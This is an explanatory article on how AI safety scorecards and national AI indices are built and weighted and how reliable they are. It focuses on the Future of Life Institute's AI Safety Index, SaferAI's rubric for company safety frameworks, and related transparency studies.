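# AI safety indices and lab scorecards: how they are made, how they gain influence and what they change

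## What AI scorecards and national AI indices are

An AI scorecard is a published set of grades or scores comparing AI companies, usually on how they handle safety or how much they disclose. A national AI index is the equivalent for countries, comparing them on AI capability, readiness, governance or safety. For example, in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed.

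Anthropic's letter grade reflects a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The score is based on experts' judgements of evidence on 37 items, including how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether its staff can safely report concerns.

### From evidence to a grade

The organisation that designs and issues a scorecard or index (its publisher) follows much the same steps for companies as for countries. It chooses what to measure, picks indicators, gathers evidence, scores it, weights the scores, combines them and publishes the result. Another publisher could reasonably choose differently at any of these steps.

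Indices differ most in what they measure. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, sorted nine national indices into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governing it responsibly, with three that do both. A country with many supercomputers and weak protection of rights could score well in the first group and badly in the second without either result being wrong. The publisher also chooses whom to rate. FLI rates companies near the frontier of capability, plus at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why Mistral is on its list.

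An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. FLI's indicators also cover bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws) and the watermarking of AI output. National indices often rely on much broader statistics. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index includes fixed telephone lines per head, the reliability of the post and the average tariff rate. Broad statistics have some relevance, since a country with poor infrastructure will struggle to adopt AI, but Puerta Pereira lists their use in place of AI-specific indicators as a limitation. An index built this way will probably look much like a ranking of countries by general economic development.

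Scorecards and indices draw on very different evidence. FLI's staff read company documents, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered. The IMF combines statistics that eight institutions already compile. A South African think tank used a network of 135 regional experts for its Global Index on Responsible AI, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The second edition of that index came out in July 2026 with data up to 30 September 2025, whereas FLI collected evidence until 3 June 2026, a month before release.

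Scoring turns the evidence into numbers or letters. The Center for AI and Digital Policy uses about the simplest method for its AI and Democratic Values Index. It scores each country on twelve questions, giving one point for a yes, half a point for a partial yes and nothing for a no. FLI asks a panel of experts for letter grades. SaferAI, a nonprofit, scores companies' safety policies against written criteria. Publishers of country rankings mostly rescale their statistics to a common range, so that patents and internet speeds can be added together.

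A composite score is a single number made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. A weight is the share of the composite score given to an indicator or group of indicators. Suppose a scorecard has two indicators, testing and disclosure, each scored out of 100. Company A gets 80 for testing and 40 for disclosure, and company B gets 55 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 65 to 60. If testing has three quarters of the weight, A leads by 70 to 60, even though the indicator scores are the same.

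Publishers differ in whether and how they combine indicators. The IMF takes a simple average of four dimensions. The *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has default weights that users can change. The European Commission's research centre left the indicators in its AI Watch Index uncombined.

The last step, publication, also involves a decision. FLI converts its averages into letter grades by rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, 0.02 short of the C+ it held in December 2025, and xAI's 0.65 is an F, 0.05 short of a D-. FLI prints the decimals next to the letters, so readers can see how narrow these margins are, but a headline saying that three companies failed is simpler than one that explains how close xAI came to passing.

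### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring of the same evidence gives the same result. The term comes from measurement theory and is used throughout the debate about these scores. If two reviewers read the same whistleblowing policy and one gives it a B and the other a D, the company's grade depends heavily on who read it.

Validity is how well a score reflects what its publisher claims to measure. Reviewers can agree perfectly on a score that has low validity. For example, the Future of Life Institute found the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said that the company undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A scorecard based only on the policy's text would have credited Meta with a protection that its employees may not have. National indices can have the same problem. The Global Center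 on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a government had an active framework on some aspect of responsible AI, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. An index that only counted frameworks would therefore overrate many governments.

For companies, the problem is greatest with safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. It might state that if tests show a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing it. Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework, and its latest update added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. Frameworks are convenient to grade because they are public and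 cover similar topics. It is much harder for an outsider to see whether a company follows its framework, and the company can rewrite it. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

### The main instruments

The table lists the best-known scorecards first and then the national indices. "Latest" means the latest edition as of early December 2026.

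| Instrument | Publisher | First; latest | What it rates | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 2024; July 2026 | Safety practices of 9 companies | 37 | Letter grades and a score |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | 2024; July 2026 | Companies' safety frameworks | Four groups | Scores and a ranking |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | 2024; September 2025, no longer maintained | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks | Weighted categories | Percentage scores |
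| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Researchers at Stanford and partner universities | 2023; 2025 | Disclosure by developers of large models | 100 | Score out of 100 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | 2019; November 2025 | AI activity in 36 countries | 42 before the 2025 revision | Score and rank, adjustable weights |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 2017; 2025 | Readiness of 195 governments | 69 | Score and rank |
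| Global AI Index | The Observer, formerly Tortoise Media | 2019; 2025 | AI capability of 93 countries | 108 | Score and rank |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 data, single edition | Readiness of 174 economies | 28 | Score from 0 to 1 |
| AGILE Index, with its Global Index for AI Safety | Yi Zeng's research group, Beijing | 2024; 2025 | AI governance in 40 countries | 43 | Score and rank |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 2024; July 2026 | Rights-respecting AI governance in 135 countries | 19 in the first edition | Score out of 100 and rank |

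An index can change considerably between editions. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) covered six companies with 42 indicators. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that advises governments, increased the number of indicators in its index from about 40 in 2024 to 69 a year later. Tortoise Media, a British news company, expanded the Global AI Index from 62 countries in 2023 to 83 in 2024, as SecurityInformed reported. It then bought the newspaper The Observer, which now publishes the index. The current edition covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators, according to Taiwan News, while Puerta Pereira counted 122 indicators in the previous one. A country can drop several places in such a ranking because the publisher has added countries that score higher or removed an indicator on which it did well.

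The Stanford tool is also changing. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and streamlined the indicators. In its *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI (2026) promised another update by the end of 2026.

### Why private bodies grade the companies

Official bodies such as the IMF rank countries. China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information, a state body, has produced an index with Peking University for seven years. Liu (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that the 2026 edition covers 46 countries with 41 indicators and puts the United States first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49.

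The company scorecards in the table all come from nonprofits, academics or, in the case of AI Lab Watch, one person. Government-backed AI safety institutes have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), and some of them test models, but none appears to publish comparative safety grades for the companies. California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI that are in force or soon will be, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. The American AI industry is therefore more regulated now than FLI chair Max Tegmark suggested when he called it "less regulated than sandwiches" in a Tech Brew article that Fortune (2025) republished. But an agency can restrict a model without telling the public how its developer's safety practices compare with those of other companies.

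One reason for the gap is that companies hold most of the evidence. Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful. For example, it does not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish that information. A regulator with the power to demand documents could do better, but until one does, a private group can at least work from public material without anyone's permission. Government testers that rely on companies for early access to models may also have a reason not to publish a league table, since it could lose them some goodwill, though this is a guess about their motives and they have not said so.

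Private publishers' scorecards reflect their own views. One of FLI's indicators is whether a company answered FLI's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that considers such a ban bad policy can lose credit even if its engineering is careful. The overall grade is therefore partly a judgement about policy, which someone who shares FLI's view of the risks may find reasonable.

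In its summary of the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that it wants to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This works only if the grades reach people whose opinion matters to the companies, and the companies respond by changing what they do and not just what they write. Researchers use the term "reactivity" for any change in behaviour that comes from being measured, whether it is real improvement or effort spent on the score alone.

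Readers can't easily tell from the scores alone whether companies' transparency has changed or the index has. The average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI attributes the fall to companies becoming less transparent. That may well be right, but an average can also fall because the publisher added less open companies or set harder questions.

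National indices raise the same difficulty, with governments in place of companies. Taiwan News reported that when Taiwan came 16th in the latest Global AI Index, a senior industry official described the island's three weakest areas as the bottlenecks keeping it out of the top ten. A policymaker was thus treating a higher rank as a goal. That doesn't show that the index measures AI capability well, or that Taiwan would gain from pursuing a higher rank. Accuracy is neither necessary nor enough for a score to be influential. It is unclear whether scorecards and indices that depend so heavily on what companies and governments choose to reveal can make them behave better, and what evidence would show that they had.

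## How an expert panel grades AI companies

The grades in FLI's AI Safety Index are the averaged opinions of a few experts. FLI's staff gather the evidence and do the arithmetic, but no formula links a company's record on any of the 37 indicators to its grade. This lets the experts notice things a checklist would miss. It also makes the scores hard for anyone else to check, which matters because some of the index's most quotable results depend on a few hundredths of a point.

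### From evidence to letter grades

In April, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) picked the nine companies for the July 2026 edition, mainly by consulting Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but FLI kept it in for one more edition because the company was still investing in very advanced AI. FLI had made the same exception for Meta in December 2025.

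FLI emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing, and most of the rest cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company and general safety practices. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI's staff preferred companies' own documents to news reports for the public evidence, although journalists supplied some facts the companies had not disclosed.

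The staff then put the evidence into grading sheets, which fill 85 pages of the published report. The sheets group the indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test them
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks (standardised tests for models), privacy, watermarking, serious incidents and military use
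- Safety frameworks (4): how the company's published framework identifies, measures and treats risks, and who is responsible
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting and the company's stance on regulation

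One indicator on the July 2025 sheets that reviewers read was whether companies test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) classed a company's account as low in detail if it only stated that tests had taken place, moderate if it explained them briefly and high if it explained them at length. On biological and chemical weapons, FLI found Anthropic's account of Claude 4 Opus highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. OpenAI's account of o3 was moderately detailed, Meta's account of Llama 4 was minimal, and DeepSeek had published nothing for R1. Reviewers weighed this indicator alongside the five others in the risk assessment domain, and their grades for the domain averaged C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, D for Meta and F for DeepSeek.

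The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks reviewers to grade companies against a fixed standard rather than rank them against each other. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) includes the first edition's standard for risk assessment. An A required a company to have a detailed understanding of all the risks from its systems, with external verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company was not seriously engaging. If the standard is still similar, it would help explain why no company gets an A, since the July 2026 panel found that almost none of them obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests.

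The seven volunteer reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) received the July 2026 sheets on 3 June, the day FLI stopped collecting evidence. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided how much each indicator should count. FLI converted the letters to numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains to get each company's overall score.

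Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, but the indicators within it have no fixed weights. An indicator therefore has more influence in a domain that has fewer of them. If a reviewer treated all the indicators within a domain equally, one on existential safety would carry about 4.2% of the overall score and one on information sharing about 1.7%. This difference follows from how FLI sorts the indicators, and FLI doesn't argue that an indicator on existential safety matters two and a half times as much.

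### What the letters hide

FLI's scale runs from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D-, the lowest pass, is 0.7 above an F. The table lists each company's domain grades in the order of the list above. The third column gives the average an outsider gets by converting those letters back into numbers. The last column gives the overall grade each company would get if FLI rounded its score to the nearest letter.

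| Company | Domain grades, July 2026 | Average of letters | Published score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B-, B-, D+, B, B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+, C, C+, D+, C, B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+, C, C, D, C-, B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+, D-, C-, F, D+, D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F, C-, D-, F, F, D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- | D |
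| Alibaba Cloud | F, C-, D-, F, D-, D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | D-, F, D, F, F, D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F, D-, F, F, F, D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F, F, F, F, F, D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears to round scores down to a grade. With ordinary rounding, six of the nine companies would get a better grade, and only Mistral would fail. FLI doesn't state this rule, but its earlier scores fit it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind got a C+ for a risk assessment score of 2.68, and in July 2025 OpenAI got an F for 0.67 on existential safety. Rounding down is defensible, since a company that falls short of a standard hasn't met it, but readers should know that two of the three Fs depend on this choice.

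OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by only 0.03 from its December 2025 level of 2.31. FLI's table marks this drop with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither has an arrow because their grades did not change.

A single reviewer could have reversed OpenAI's drop. If four people graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter more, the domain average would have risen by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, enough to restore the C+. The number of graders per domain in July 2026 is unknown. It was at least four in the first edition, and in December 2025 FLI required at least three. Sometimes it may have been exactly three, because two Fs and one D- would produce xAI's 0.23 on existential safety in July 2025, although four Fs and two D-s would give the same figure.

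The recomputed averages also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, whereas FLI has Z.ai ahead by 0.01. The two companies have the same letter in five domains, and in the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai must therefore have had higher numerical scores in some of the domains where the letters match. An F can stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and a third of all the domain grades in the table are Fs. Every recomputed average is lower than the published score because converting domain scores to letters rounds them down.

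The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all have a C+ for risk assessment. FLI says that OpenAI leads in this domain, but the letter grades don't show it.

The first two editions printed a decimal score for every domain. Averaging those scores reproduces all seven published overall scores for July 2025 and comes within 0.02 of those for December 2024. The July 2026 report prints only letter grades for the domains, so readers can no longer repeat even this last step of the calculation. FLI could easily restore the decimals without revealing any reviewer's grades.

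It would also help readers catch mistakes, and there are a few. The results chapter of the July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ where the table has a C. According to the key findings, no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, although the highest grade is a D+. The Future of Life Institute's website explains the grades with a scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, but the scale has only whole letters and doesn't include the C+ the institute awards Anthropic. These mistakes don't affect the scores, but they could easily mislead someone trying to work out what a grade means.

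### Four editions, four different tests

FLI publishes the index about twice a year and tries to keep it stable enough to show trends. The table shows how the method and results have changed. Z.ai appears as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
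| Survey questions | 85 | 34 | 34 | 35 |
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Z.ai | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
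| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | F (0.33) |

The index changed most after its first edition, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cut the indicators from 42 to 33. FLI's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34, but the full report lists 33. The indicators on carbon offsets and military uses were among those dropped, though one similar to the military indicator returned in July 2026. Every company graded in both editions except Zhipu AI scored higher in the second. Hardin (2025) announced the results for FLI under the title *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. Google DeepMind's score had risen by 0.21, but OpenAI's had risen by 0.78.

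In the first edition, companies that chose not to engage with the survey also lost one grade step in the transparency domain; in later editions, answering the survey is one of the indicators. FLI also planned a bonus for the smaller firms, xAI and Zhipu AI, on the grounds that the leading companies should meet a higher standard. It then dropped the bonus for simplicity and said that this made no difference to the ranking. That is true if the bonus was a third of a grade step, as in the reviewers' instructions. But FLI describes it as a third of a point in its account of its method, and a bonus of that size would have raised Zhipu AI's score to 1.44, above OpenAI's.

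Later changes look smaller but can still matter. For December 2025, FLI replaced two one-off tests of how well models resist attack with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, because nobody could repeat the tests on newer models. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments. In July 2026, it added military use and the handling of serious incidents to the domain on current harms.

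Between July and December 2025, FLI also moved its lobbying indicator from governance to information sharing. In July the panel had given lobbying significant weight in the governance grade. Reviewers credited xAI's chief executive and Anthropic for supporting a Californian safety bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation. By December, governance grades had fallen for Anthropic (A- to B-) and xAI (C- to D) and risen for OpenAI (C- to C+), Google DeepMind (D to C-) and Meta (D- to D). This is the pattern you would expect from moving the indicator, even if no company had changed anything. Some companies did change (Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, shared more about their whistleblowing policies), but that should have raised Anthropic's governance grade rather than lowered it.

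DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to trust. In July 2025 FLI acknowledged that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might disadvantage Chinese companies, since it rewards self-regulation and disclosure, which are less customary in China. For the next edition it added a section on Chinese regulation to the grading sheets, and Yi Zeng, an AI professor in Beijing, joined the panel. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02. Seven months later it fell to 0.47, although the section and Zeng were both still in place. The reviewers probably had little evidence about the company and read it differently each time, since DeepSeek's safety practices are unlikely to have improved that much in five months and then collapsed.

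The panel has changed with every edition. Four people have served on all of them: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, left after the first edition because he lacked time. Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 did not take part in the July 2026 edition, and Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, joined.

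FLI reasonably describes the panel as largely unchanged. Of the eight companies in both of the latest editions, all but Meta lost points. Companies may have become less careful, as the reviewers' comments about abandoned pledges suggest, but a slightly harsher panel would produce the same result. FLI could largely settle the question by publishing separate averages for the six reviewers who graded both editions.

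Trend arrows can also miss changes. Anthropic has no arrow for July 2026 because its overall score fell by only 0.01, yet all six of its domain grades had changed since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. Risk assessment fell from B to C+ and information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four rose. The safety frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, though a reviewer wrote in the same edition that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade and the comment don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's score in that domain had been 2.65 in December, so an increase of 0.05 was enough for a B-, and reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed. But a reader who saw only the letter grade would conclude that the framework had improved.

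### The case for discretion, and against it

FLI lets reviewers choose the weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. In July 2025, one reviewer gave extra weight to how companies treat risks and who is in charge, explaining that how well a company understands the danger hardly matters if nobody has the power to act. A fixed formula would have to set such priorities in advance for every company.

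A panel's discretion is most useful where a company's documents look better than its conduct, as with Meta's whistleblowing policy. The July 2026 panel found the same mismatch at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, and could take it into account. Four companies without a safety framework got a little credit for signing voluntary safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as generic. A checklist that awarded a point for each signature would have given them more credit and probably been less accurate.

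Giving reviewers discretion makes the grades less consistent. In July 2025 FLI conceded that flexible weighting "may introduce inconsistencies", and its later reports describe an inherent tension between expert discretion and treating every company alike. When grading governance in July 2026, for example, reviewers had almost no evidence about whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some concluded that there was little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. A reviewer who counts the absence of scandals in a company's favour will grade it higher than one who wants to see a policy, and FLI doesn't specify which approach to take. First-edition reviewers could also draw on knowledge from outside the grading sheets, so two people with the same sheets weren't necessarily judging the same evidence.

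Readers can't tell from the published results how much the reviewers disagree. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". This is reasonable, because a professor may not want a company that funds colleagues or hires students to know who gave it an F. But it means nobody outside FLI can measure the index's reliability. An average of C could come from a panel that agreed on a C or from one split between As and Fs. FLI could protect its reviewers and still publish the number of graders in each domain and the range of their grades.

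The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue a company's safety culture, and that the panel's backgrounds inevitably affect its judgements. FLI chose reviewers for the first edition mainly from universities, which it said was to reduce conflicts of interest, and has since drawn them from academia and nonprofits. This avoids one source of bias, but people who have worked inside these companies might know better which safeguards make a difference. On current harms, FLI wants readers to treat benchmark results as a floor, since these tests leave out much of the harm AI does in use.

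Some of the differences between companies are too large to come from one reviewer's taste. A reviewer who disliked a company might grade it a full letter too low in every domain. If all seven reviewers graded everything, this would lower the company's overall score by 0.14 points. If each domain had only three graders, always including that reviewer, it would lower the score by 0.33. Third-placed Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 over fourth-placed Meta is larger than that, and so, narrowly, is Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI. A bias shared by most of the panel could still produce gaps of this size, and averaging would not remove it. One reviewer changing one grade by a single step could reverse the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

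## How written rubrics score companies' published documents

A rubric removes most of the reviewers' discretion by setting out beforehand the criteria, what a document must contain to meet each one, and how much each counts. If the publisher also prints its reasons, readers who think a score is wrong can trace it to the passage it was based on and dispute it, whereas FLI's panel grades can't be traced this way.

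SaferAI, based in France, has one of the most detailed rubrics. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* to score twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

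SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with security measures, for example) and governance. Scorers give each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wanted to separate a bare mention from no mention. In the middle of the scale, a scorer who is unsure between two neighbouring values has to choose between scores 25 points apart.

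Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. One researcher gave the initial scores in the first three dimensions and another gave those in governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. For each score, the team published the passages it relied on, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement, which together ran to over 100,000 words.

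SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything the companies published, which favoured large companies that publish a lot. The later ratings scored only the companies' frameworks, also because a research paper shows only what a company did once, while a framework commits it to continuing a practice. The narrower scope can still seem harsh. Anthropic got 0% for open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model to discover unexpected dangers) because its framework doesn't mention the practice, even though the company had described it in a 2022 paper.

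The rubric gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may". When Google DeepMind revised its framework, it changed a promise that its safety arguments "will be updated" to say that they "may be updated if deemed necessary", and its score for monitoring safeguards fell. Companies have a legal reason to prefer the weaker wording, since California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

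### One criterion, from text to score

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept, at least in words. The framework must define it "clearly and explicitly" for every type of risk it covers. The table shows what five companies' frameworks included and how Stelling and colleagues scored them.

| Company | What the framework offers | Score |
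|---|---|---|
| Meta | Six catastrophic outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| OpenAI | A definition of severe harm: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 50% |
| xAI | A threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control | 50% |
| Anthropic | A promise to keep risks below "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define | 25% |
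| Google DeepMind | A reference to "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining the terms | 10% |

This criterion makes up a third of the score for defining a tolerance. That score makes up 80% of its section, the section makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, and the dimension makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore accounts for 2.3% of the overall score, and Meta's 50-point advantage over Anthropic on it amounts to 1.2 points overall. The two other criteria for defining a tolerance require probabilities, and no company got more than 10% on either.

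The ordering looks sensible, but the scores in the middle are debatable. One of Meta's six outcomes is the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skills. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. The scorers considered both to be implicit tolerances, but gave Meta 75% and Anthropic 25%. The two do differ, since Meta describes a harm and Anthropic describes what a model can do, but another careful scorer might have given both 50%.

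xAI also lost credit for not setting a tolerance for loss of control, a risk that Meta's framework doesn't mention at all. Meta pays for this omission under a different criterion, on covering the known risks, where it got 25% and xAI got 50%. On this one, though, it was easier for Meta to cover all its risks because it had listed fewer of them.

### Low scores and a "peer ceiling"

No company got much more than a third of the available points. The table gives the results of Stelling and colleagues for each dimension.

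| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
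| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

Nearly all the frameworks share some gaps. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three got at most 10%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

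The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria. SaferAI combines these best scores using its usual weights. For example, the best scores on the oversight criteria were OpenAI's 90% for a board committee that oversees safety and Anthropic's 75% for a governing body outside its board. Their average, 83%, is the ceiling for oversight, although no company scored above 50% on oversight overall.

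The ceiling is three times the median, so Stelling and colleagues argue that companies could improve a lot by copying each other. They suggest that the gap in governance (75% against a median of 20%) exists because companies haven't adopted practices that banks have used for years, such as board risk committees. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for advanced AI.

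The 54% is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of what is achievable. It is based on the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so it includes the scorers' most generous mistakes. For 16 of the criteria, the best score came from a company other than the five leading developers, such as G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write. A company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on the promise soon. Even so, most of the best scores came from the leading developers, so the point that they could learn from each other seems right.

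### Rubrics that ask yes or no

A simpler rubric scores each criterion as met or unmet. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then scored 16 companies on their own disclosures up to the end of 2024. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%) and Anthropic 24, while Apple came last with four. The average was 53.3%.

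The weakest area was protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% can be right. No company met all three indicators, so the average could be at most 20.8%, which would require each of the other five companies to have met two.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often their scorers agreed, which SaferAI did not report. Two scorers independently rated all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and gave the same yes-or-no answer for 363, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random, and saying yes about as often as the final scores do, would agree about half the time. The scorers were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Only one indicator separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and the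 scorers disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for a typical company.

The whole team discussed each disagreement until it settled on a score, and wrote more specific criteria as it did so. This should have made the final scores more consistent than the first ones. But the team wrote some of the criteria after seeing the evidence, which is probably unavoidable with commitments as vague as "protecting children".

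Yes-or-no scoring can also give odd results when a question doesn't apply. Four of the indicators are about marking AI-generated images and audio. Wang and colleagues gave these points to companies that make no image or audio models, because those companies had nothing to mark. Such a company starts with 13 points out of 100, as many as Apple got in total.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way. It defines each of its 100 indicators with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the evidence for the other six. They used AI agents to help with the search, and a person checked everything the agents found. The researchers also discussed the results with companies, which could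 clarify or add to their disclosures. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

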